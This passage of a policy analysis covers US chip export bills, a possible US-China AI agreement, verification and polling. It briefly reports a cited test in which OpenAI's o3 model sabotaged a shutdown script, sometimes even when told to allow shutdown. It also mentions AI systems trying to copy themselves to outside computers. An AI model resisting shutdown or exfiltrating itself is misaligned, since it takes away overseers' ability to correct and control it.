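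The deadlines are short. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary opposing the act in the pro-Trump newsletter amuse on X, gives them as 150 days in the Senate version, with one possible waiver of up to 90 days, and 240 days in the House version. The Senate text covers every deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machine, the older type that Chinese factories depend on. MATCH would not change chip licences, but over several years it could do more for the American lead than a ban on the H200, a chip Beijing does not want.

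The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce authority over Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, which would settle the legal doubts about the department's November rule. The act would not require Commerce to use this authority, so a later president could let the renting resume.

### What the 42 to 2 vote measured

The committee reached its 42 to 2 vote by compromise. Votes that lopsided are rare on a subject where the White House has taken a side. The original sponsors of Mast's bill, the U.S. House's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025), were all Republicans. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, had a rival bill, the U.S. House's *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025), which would have banned H200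 sales altogether. At least 13 Democrats cosponsored it.

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes the compromise the two sides reached in January. It included a ban on the strongest chips, which Meeks expected to keep Nvidia's Blackwell generation out of China for at least two years. Mast said the new text drew partly on technical help from the administration. Meeks voted for the bill, though he would have preferred to ban the H200 as well. Two Republicans, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, cast the only no votes, and neither explained his vote at the meeting.

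At the same meeting Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed adding a statement that selling H200s to China endangered national security. The statement would not have blocked any sales, but the committee rejected it along party lines. Republicans were willing to write rules for future sales but not to criticise the sale Trump had just approved.

A committee vote also carries little risk for members, who can take a position on China knowing that party leaders may never bring the bill to the floor. Eleven months after the committee vote on AI OVERWATCH, its supporters were still looking for a way to pass it. Congress had already dropped the GAIN AI Act from one defence bill under pressure from Nvidia.

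Republican leaders backed the bills only after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. In mid-November Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said new limits were very likely. Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, did not signal support until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

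The consensus may outlast the scandal, since Cotton, Jim Banks of Indiana and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, all Republicans, were sponsoring the bills months before it broke. The scandal seems to have changed how far party leaders would go more than it changed the opinions of members who follow the subject. Those leaders also have a reason to act that is unrelated to Nvidia. If they don't pass limits in December, while they can write the terms, Democrats will write them in January.

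### The defence bill

Supporters have been trying since the summer to attach the bills to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, the NDAA. By mid-July three of them, AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH, were candidates for inclusion. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. By September Republicans had agreed to put the measures in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that leaders add to a bill all at once. The defence bill then stalled until after the elections.

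In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. By the end of November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. They had few working days left, and Congress also had to renew government funding before 11 December.

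As of 3 December, lawmakers were circulating revised language from all three bills, but negotiators had not announced which parts they would keep in the final text.

The White House has not endorsed the bills, but it has moved from simply opposing them to helping write them, which can let it leave itself exceptions. It added provisions to AI OVERWATCH on Chinese use of foreign data centres and gave technical comments on MATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The newsletter amuse on X says the White House has also asked congressional staff to limit MATCH to equipment for advanced chips.

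Trump may have to accept some limits on chip sales to get the rest of the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings says Trump wants higher defence spending and money for the war in Iran, so he will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. West may be too confident, because Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, though Congress overrode him. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at 65% at most.

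MATCH looks the most likely to be dropped. It had the most opposition in committee, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The European Union objects to it too.

### Should Congress tie the president's hands?

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked AI OVERWATCH in January by endorsing a post claiming it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". Mast answered that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s, but that he advised the opposite. He told the committee that Congress had no business regulating chips for video games, but that it should oversee these chips as it oversees arms sales because they would shape future wars.

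The newsletter amuse on X develops Sacks's argument with a case from 2025. Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, and in return Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths. The deal would have looked like a concession to someone who considered only the American rule, but Trump knew what he was getting for it. If Congress had written the rule into law, he could not have offered to suspend it.

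Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, objects to this kind of bargaining. In September he accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wanted Congress to set the policy in legislation rather than leave the administration to settle it in talks with Beijing that included technology executives.

Sacks has a point that matters for a compute agreement, because chips are among the few things Washington could offer China in exchange for inspections or a slowdown. But Beijing might trust an offer more if Congress had already approved it.

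Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted "present" in January, said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review at the start of the licensing process so that it would not delay production. Three trade associations warned senators in October that technical definitions in law go out of date. A permanent ban would make this problem worse, because by 2030 a chip just above the 21,000-point line might be no better than Huawei's own chips, but selling it to China would still be illegal.

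Opponents of a ban also repeat Huang's argument that it would protect Huawei's home market. Hawks reply, according to The Business Times, that export controls have already slowed China's progress in making AI chips, and that the resulting gap is worth defending even if some chips still reach China. Beijing's refusal of the H200 helps their case for now. Supporters of trade add that Chinese revenue pays for American research, but H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

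Even if Congress passed a law, Commerce might not enforce it firmly. Both parties complain that the department's export agency has too few experts, and the certifications in AI OVERWATCH depend on the judgement of officials who work for the president.

### The Democratic majority

The incoming Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, is no softer on chips than the current one. Schumer was an original cosponsor of MATCH. Warren cosponsored AI OVERWATCH with Banks, and as the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee she is in line to chair the Senate panel that would review chip licences. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker on 3 January, said in November that he "strongly" supported the chip provisions and would work to keep them in the defence bill.

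Democrats also have less reason than Republicans to hold back from opposing chip sales. The sales let them attack Trump as weak on China and too close to a billionaire donor, and they would lose that line of attack if they defended a smaller US lead over China. In January, the Democrats on Mast's committee wanted to ban H200 sales to China, and Republicans protected Trump's decision to allow them.

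Some of the Democrats' opposition may be to Trump more than to chip sales. White House spokesman Kush Desai accused the same Democrats of standing by while the Biden administration let technology flow abroad. Biden did allow Nvidia to sell some chips in China, though his rules barred the H200. A Democratic president might therefore hear fewer complaints from Democrats in Congress. Warren's objection is partly about who makes the decision, and a president could answer it by bringing an agreement to Congress. That would not satisfy Schumer, who objects to giving China the technology at all.

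If Congress drops the chip provisions from the defence bill in December, Democrats can try again in January. Even with every Democratic senator in favour, they would probably need four Republicans to end debate on a separate bill. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 11 Republicans to override him, as many as a president would need for a treaty with China.

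## Who in Washington wants an AI agreement with China?

Some members of Congress who want to keep chips from China support negotiating with it. On 23 September 2026, 17 Democratic senators asked Donald Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on AI and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems. Some of those senators have spent years trying to stop chip sales to China.

### The letter of the 17 senators

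Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter, which the senators sent the day before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes the letter's main passages. The senators wanted the two presidents to discuss standards for developing and testing AI models, monitoring of those models, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". The quoted passages do not mention chips or compute. In them, the senators say international cooperation is needed to protect "American safety and leadership in AI", so they were not offering to give up the lead.

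IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators thought neither country had adequate safeguards. American companies were testing advanced models under a voluntary scheme. China reportedly required testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. They suggested the pause as one way to keep AI from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also said Congress should not wait for Beijing before passing stronger rules at home.

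The senators' precedent was nuclear arms control. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other but still reached agreements that each side could check, and the senators wanted the same detailed technical work on AI.

The effect of a pause on the American lead would depend on where each country had to stop. Suppose the best American models are six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If both countries stopped work on the same day, the gap would stay at six months. If they agreed not to go beyond the best existing model, Chinese laboratories could keep working until they matched it, and the gap would close. Opponents would assume the second kind of pause unless the agreement clearly ruled it out.

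In a speech to the United Nations shortly before the letter, Trump opposed a global body to govern AI and said he would not stifle the technology while America was ahead, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's report on the letter. The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no formal agreement.

House Democrats made similar but mostly milder requests that month. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona circulated a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort to set AI rules (Gold 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). Another group, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California, called for sustained talks with China about AI risks. A House bill from Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, also of California, would go further than a letter by directing the administration to negotiate, but even if it became law, Congress could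 not make a president reach an agreement.

### Sanders's treaty

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, wants much more. On 13 September he called on Trump to negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had just agreed that AI companies should slow down. Sanders considered this inadequate and wrote that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*.

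Sanders has also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House. It would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The American pause would not depend on China's agreement. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, so Sanders would not necessarily drop the chip controls to get his treaty.

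Sanders's model is the INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. The treaty helps his case less than it might seem to, because it required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, whereas a pause on AI would hold back the country that is ahead. The treaty also had the support of a Republican president. Trump, by contrast, said on the day of Sanders's appeal that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, Common Dreams reported.

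### Republicans who favour talks

Several Republican senators support talking to China about AI, though none appears to have asked for a pause. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the administration said it would discuss how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed a dialogue about "parameters, just so there is some kind of international agreement". Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively at the September summit, but added that it was "very important that we continue to lead" in AI (IANS).

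Some conservatives outside Congress would go further than either senator. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong international agreement with Xi to end a reckless competition.

Jim Banks of Indiana, one of the leading Republican supporters of chip controls, has given the clearest account of what he would accept. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces a letter he sent to senior officials while Trump was in China in May 2026. Banks called it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI there but described supporters of a "grand bargain" as naive. His test for a policy was whether the United States would benefit from it even if China cheated. If so, the United States should adopt it and invite China to do the same.

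A rule requiring companies to report any AI system that tries to copy itself to outside computers would pass, because the United States would learn of dangerous incidents whether or not Chinese companies reported theirs. A compute cap would almost certainly fail, because most of its value to the United States would depend on Chinese compliance.

Banks and Sanders both fear losing control of AI. Banks wrote that there are unresolved questions about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control. Sanders wants a pause before companies build AI that is better than people at AI research. Banks thinks America must build it first because America is the country most likely to handle it safely.

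### Why opponents expect China to cheat

Democrats are divided too. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, told Semafor that he was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected talks to lead to theft of intellectual property. The worry about theft is reasonable even for modest talks, because an American official who explains how a lab tests a model for dangerous abilities may also reveal something about how the model works.

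Brookings suggests keeping such a dialogue separate from negotiation. Each side would explain how it assesses and reduces a specific risk, and the two could reach understandings without making formal commitments. Cheating would then matter little, because there would be few promises to break. This approach answers objections to the talks Lankford supports well, but it does not help the 17 senators much, because they asked for a formal agreement.

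*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, July 2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, makes the broadest case against an agreement. It gives two reasons why China would want limits on AI. The first is that China intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. Dodge and Hochberg say China has behaved this way in trade, using its access to foreign markets while protecting its own. The second is that China is behind in models and hardware, so it gains from anything that slows the leader.

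Dodge is a scholar at the institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They support their argument with three historical cases.

| Case | What Dodge and Hochberg say went wrong | How well it fits an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty | Other countries knew that Germany was violating its limits but did not enforce them | Well, if Washington would hesitate to respond to Chinese cheating |
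| Nuclear treaties with Moscow | The Soviet Union, and later Russia, often broke them while the United States complied | Partly, because the record is mixed |
| Atoms for Peace | Nuclear technology shared for civilian use helped some countries' weapons programmes | Well for an exchange involving chips, poorly for a freeze |

Other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but hesitated to enforce it, so better inspections would not have helped. An American president who caught China hiding chips might also hesitate, especially if ending the agreement would hurt the stock market or restart a race that frightened voters. But the United States would start in a stronger position than the European democracies of the 1930s, which Dodge and Hochberg say failed to arm themselves sufficiently. Under a freeze, it would still have several times China's compute when it discovered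 the violation.

The Soviet record is less one-sided than they suggest. Both superpowers largely kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, although the treaty never came into force. Sanders's favourite example, the 1987 treaty, supports both sides. The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles as required, but the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Verification worked, since American intelligence had detected the missile, but Washington could not persuade Moscow to give it up, which is the failure Dodge and Hochberg describe.

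Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, resembles only some AI agreements. A freeze would not transfer any technology to China, but an exchange of chips for inspections would. The MIRI draft might too, since it presumes approval for chip sales between members.

### Could inspectors check an agreement?

Verification matters most in the dispute because the senators made it a condition. Dodge and Hochberg call it "almost impossible" against a hostile government. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein within a day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also claim that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped.

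They are right about how people use a model, and probably about research on algorithms, since a better training method may exist only as a few pages of code. The claim is much less convincing for large data centres. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's site at Horinger partly from satellite images, without China's help. Inspectors with access to the building could count the chips. They would still have trouble finding small sites, and estimates of smuggled chips vary fivefold, which shows how much outsiders can miss.

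Most of the items on the senators' list are hard to verify. Beijing could promise to test its models and keep people in control of its drones, but Washington would have few ways to check. A pause would be somewhat easier to verify, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks. But inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving customers, and under MIRI's draft the chips would be switched off in doubtful cases. So the more verification the senators insist on, the more their agreement would have to cover chips and data centres, which they may have hoped to leave out.

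Dodge and Hochberg's alternative would also be hard to verify. They want strict controls on everything China needs for AI, including rented computers and the "chips already in the wild". To enforce these, American officials would have to find chips in or near China without Beijing's permission. They themselves describe how badly the present controls leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with disguising where servers with Nvidia chips were going, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services.

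But a leak in export controls hurts the United States less than a treaty violation would. Suppose again that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and that China secretly obtains five more. Under export controls, American companies could meanwhile double their compute, and the ratio would be 200 to 15, or about 13 to 1. Under a freeze, they would still have 100, and the ratio would be less than 7 to 1. A supporter of the freeze can reply that 7 to 1 is still a large lead. Equal caps would leave the United States no lead to absorb a violation, so distrust of China is a much stronger argument against them than against a freeze.

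Dodge and Hochberg are less persuasive when they conclude that America should go "as quickly as possible". Their own paper cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. They treat this as a reason to stop such systems from spreading to rivals, but do not explain why a faster American programme would be able to control them. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this evidence and the argument about verification.)

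### Who also wants chip controls?

Elizabeth Warren signed the letter the same day she joined Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim at a news conference to demand limits on China's access to chips. Schumer said Trump "must draw a hard line" with Xi, according to Roll Call.

IANS names five of the 17 signatories, and these can be compared with the names on four Democratic statements about technology exports. In July 2025 a group of senators objected to renewed Nvidia sales and wrote that chip limits had been "the defining barrier for the PRC's efforts to achieve AI parity" (Axios' *Democrats denounce AI chip sales to China* (2025)). That October, Senate Democrats told Trump that AI chips should never be a bargaining chip. In November 2025 another group asked him to restore a suspended export rule (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*).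 A year later nine senators urged him to press Xi on advanced semiconductor exports, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nine Democratic senators urge Trump to confront Xi, Putin at APEC*.

| Signatory of the AI letter | July 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chris Van Hollen, Maryland | no | no | yes | yes |
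| Ben Ray Luján, New Mexico | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tammy Duckworth, Illinois | no | no | no | yes |
| Maria Cantwell, Washington | no | no | no | no |

Four of the five signed at least one. Warren has done the most. She also cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act and joined Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, in asking the administration to encourage companies to keep most of their computing infrastructure for leading models in the United States (The Hill's *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*). Duckworth signed another statement accusing Trump of handing China "the keys to the castle of 21st century global technological dominance" (The Tribune's *Top Senate Democrats slam Trump for 'dangerously weak' China trade concessions*).

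Cantwell is the exception, but she does not support parity either. She has said the United States must win the AI race, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. The five named senators are too few to show what all 17 think, especially since reporters tend to name the best-known ones.

### What if Beijing asks for chips?

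A senator can support both a pause and chip controls without contradiction. The pause would reduce the danger from the most advanced models, and the controls would keep China from using the time to catch up in compute. America could keep buying chips during a pause, and even a freeze on compute would preserve the present ratio of American to Chinese compute. The controls would also limit the damage if China cheated, because it would have fewer chips.

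Beijing would have little reason to accept these terms unless it was very afraid of AI, because it would give up its chance to catch up and get no chips in return. China's 2025 proposals for governing AI included technology sharing, so it might ask for that instead.

The senators have already opposed that concession. Warren, Van Hollen and Luján joined Wyden, Schumer and other colleagues in signing the November 2025 letter, in which they asked that export controls be "no longer used as a bargaining chip". Read literally, this rules out trading chips for anything, including a pause or inspections. The senators were objecting to a trade deal, and some of them might feel differently about a treaty that made AI safer. But they would have to explain why they would accept a concession in exchange for Chinese promises about AI after calling the same concession a threat to national security when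 it was made for rare earths.

Equal caps would be even harder to defend. In a July 2025 letter, Warren and her colleagues praised the chip controls for preventing AI parity. Opponents could easily quote it against any senator who signed it and later voted for a parity treaty.

The two aims could still be compatible if China settled for something other than chips, such as lower tariffs or a say in how the inspections worked. It might also accept an equal ceiling on training runs, which would require no change in export controls. Senators who care mainly about chips might tolerate such a ceiling, but those who want America to have the best models would not.

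### How far 17 signatures go

The 17 senators who signed the letter, all Democrats, are 34 short of a Senate majority and 50 short of the 67 votes a treaty would need if every senator were present. Even if all 17 and the other 39 Democrats in the next Senate voted for a treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans. Some senators who did not sign may agree with the letter, but Blumenthal's doubts show that a president could not count on every Democrat.

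The signatures are also weak evidence of how the 17 would vote. The signers asked Trump to hold talks and consider a pause, but they did not commit to supporting whatever terms the talks produced. Henry Jackson demanded equality in 1972 and still opposed SALT II. Warren could vote for a verified pause that kept the chip controls and against a treaty with equal compute caps without contradicting the letter.

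## Would voters accept parity?

Like Elizabeth Warren, many Americans want slower AI development with the United States still ahead of China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have said both.

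Equal caps on compute would bring the slowdown these people want but end the US lead they also want. Pollsters do not appear to have asked whether the two countries should have equal compute, so these people's preference has to be inferred from answers to other questions.

### How much do Americans care about leading?

In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans and Republican leaners were more likely to say extremely or very important (54%) than Democrats and Democratic leaners (34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to say so (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

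Other polls seem to show a stronger wish to lead, mostly because their headline figures include milder answers. Gallup's 79% is close to the 77% who told Pew that leading was at least somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but only 37% gave it a 10. About three-quarters of Americans therefore want the United States to lead in AI, including perhaps two-fifths who feel strongly about it.

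RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND concludes that the worry comes from attitudes to China in general. If so, a president could convince voters that a treaty made AI safer and still not reassure them about China.

Americans also rank competing with China below other goals. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

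### Does mentioning China change the answer?

Support for caution is weaker in some polls that mention China, especially when the question says the United States might fall behind. The table compares Gallup's result with five others, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), and Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026).

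| Poll | What caution might cost, according to the question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% for independent safety standards, 9% against | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Gallup | Slower AI development | 80% for keeping safety rules, 9% for developing AI as quickly as possible | Vigers and Lall |
| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China" | 8 in 10 for care, 2 in 10 for speed | Balara |
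| Harvard CAPS/Harris, September 2026 | Less priority for competing with China | Two-thirds for safe use | Stagwell |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Possibly giving up the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| Politico, September 2026 | Possibly falling behind | Split | Goddard |

These polls asked different questions of different people, so the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to China. The Fox result also doesn't fit the pattern, but its question mentioned China only as a reason for speed, without saying that a careful country would fall behind. Politico's respondents had to consider that possibility, and they split even though 63% of them thought AI might really destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize the lead.

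A better test is to question the same people before and after they consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, did this in an older survey. Afterward, 33% wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, apparently 14 points more than before. That is a large change, but two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option.

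In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults five arguments for and five against testing AI programs before companies or agencies could use them for decisions such as loans and hiring (*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Majorities found all ten at least somewhat convincing. Afterwards, 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. But none of the five opposing arguments mentioned China, so respondents did not hear the objection that Trump and Senator Ted Cruz make most prominently.

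Support for a pause also depends on which answers a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until companies proved it safe. Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, which 47% of its respondents chose, while only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. A senator who supports a mutual pause could cite the higher figure for stopping, but many of the respondents it counts might prefer a milder policy.

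### Do they want a deal with China?

The most direct question about an AI agreement went only to Republicans. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favours AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% supported Trump negotiating an agreement and 9% opposed it. The question said he could "sit across the table from China and force them to agree to American rules", and that the deal would stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons and make sure America set the global standard.

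Few Republicans would object to a deal in which China made all the concessions, but the result does suggest that they don't consider talking to Beijing about AI a betrayal in itself. Voters in general will also accept deals with China on other subjects. In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 73% viewed the extension of the US-China trade deal favourably, and a majority thought Xi Jinping's state visit was worth it.

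An agreement to limit AI would need more trust than a promise to buy soybeans, because cheating would be harder to detect. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such an agreement, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Many of them might accept an agreement with strict inspections, but the published results do not show this.

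There is even less evidence about chips. In a poll Axios (2024) reported in December, 62% of adults supported banning exports of AI products to hostile foreign countries, though "AI products" could mean software as well as chips. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority supported slowing China's AI development, which is the purpose of the chip controls. Both surveys were conducted before Trump approved the H200 sales and the Nvidia scandal broke. Neither included a question about whether people would trade chips for inspections of Chinese data centres.

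### What would they make of equal compute?

Most Americans do not know that the United States is ahead in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, while 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. Republicans were a little more likely than Democrats to put the United States first, but in both parties more people chose China than the United States.

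A voter who thinks China is winning would probably assume it has plenty of chips, though a country can be more advanced without having more compute. To that voter, an equal limit would sound like a way to catch up. Opponents would immediately reply that the United States has about seven times China's compute and would be giving up that lead. Some early support for a parity treaty could therefore rest on a mistake that the debate would correct.

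A pollster could describe the same treaty in two very different ways:

- Should the United States and China accept equal limits on AI computing power, so that neither can race ahead?
- Should the United States give up its seven-to-one lead over China in AI computing power?

Both questions would be accurate. The polls on safety suggest that the first would get much more support, but we won't know how much more until pollsters ask each question to a random half of the same sample.

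The Change Research question is the nearest substitute for one about a treaty, but the differences between the two could push the answer in either direction. The question asks voters to risk a Chinese lead in return for stricter rules at home, whereas equal caps would also restrain China and keep it from pulling ahead. That should make a treaty easier to accept. But the question presents the loss of the American lead as a possibility, while a parity treaty would make it certain and put it in writing.

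A freeze on compute fits the polls better than equal caps do. It would slow development and keep the present ratio of American to Chinese compute, so the 59% or more in Gallup's survey who wanted both safety rules and an American lead would not have to give up one for the other.

### What happened to support for SALT II

People can favour an arms agreement in general and then turn against the one their president signs. Public support for SALT II began to fall during 1979, before the worst of the crises abroad. In the spring Carter had not yet signed the treaty, so people were judging only the idea of one. By the summer its terms were public, and critics were saying that it conceded superiority to the Soviet Union.

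Opponents of the treaty relied on this difference. In a 1980 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, several of them accepted that most Americans favoured "a SALT agreement" but claimed that people turned against Carter's once they learned it was unequal and left out the Backfire bomber. They offered no polling for this, and growing distrust of Carter could have had the same effect.

A compute treaty could lose early supporters in the same way. One treaty is a weak basis for a forecast, but equal compute caps would require the United States to make the larger cut, while SALT II required the Soviet Union to do so.

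### The data-centre election

AI mattered in the November 2026 elections mainly because of data centres. In NBC's exit poll, reported in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters said AI and data centres were crucial to their choice for Congress, and another 33% said they were a major factor. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

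If the election was a mandate, it was about electricity bills, jobs and land. In the same exit poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centres, nearly all to restrict them, and the industry lost all but one or two. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), voters worry most that data centres will raise electricity prices. None of the published exit-poll results concern China, chip exports or an international agreement.

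The issue was also less decisive than the 56% figure suggests. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. A voter can call something a major factor and still care more about the price of food. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Reason adds that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not.

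These voters could still affect the compute lead without thinking about China. Texas has about a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Its next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on construction. If she stopped all the planned construction in Texas and companies did not replace it elsewhere, the country would add about a quarter less capacity than planned. Companies would more likely move the projects to other states.

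A president could also use this anger to win support for a freeze, since a limit on compute would mean fewer new data centres. Some voters who never think about arms control might support it for that reason. But many people who object to a data centre in their own town may be happy to see one built in another state, and opponents of a freeze would ask why China should get a say.

### Who would explain the deal to the public?

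Trump would be the most useful advocate, because his voters care most about staying ahead. The experiments on hawks and doves suggest that a leader with a tough reputation has an advantage in making peace. ARI's question used that reputation by describing him forcing China to accept American rules. He could not describe equal caps that way, and he has spent the past year arguing that slowing down would help China. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, so he might win over Republicans but put off everyone else.

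A Democratic president's party worries less about the lead, but the president would have trouble reaching Republicans. Neither party has much authority on AI. About 4 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on the subject. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge.

AI executives would be poor substitutes. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If Dario Amodei or Sam Altman endorsed a treaty, many voters would suspect that it protected their businesses. Generals helped the case for New START and might be more convincing, especially if they said the armed forces would have all the compute they needed.

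Opponents can argue that AI is a race, which voters have heard for years. Cruz was describing it that way as early as 2016, according to ArcaMax. Opponents can also say that parity would make the United States "equal to China", which is easier to explain than a training ceiling or an inspection schedule. Supporters would do best to talk about human control of AI, which about 8 in 10 Americans consider highly important. They would then have to explain why human control required parity with China, when a freeze or an equal ceiling on training might achieve it and preserve the American lead in chips.
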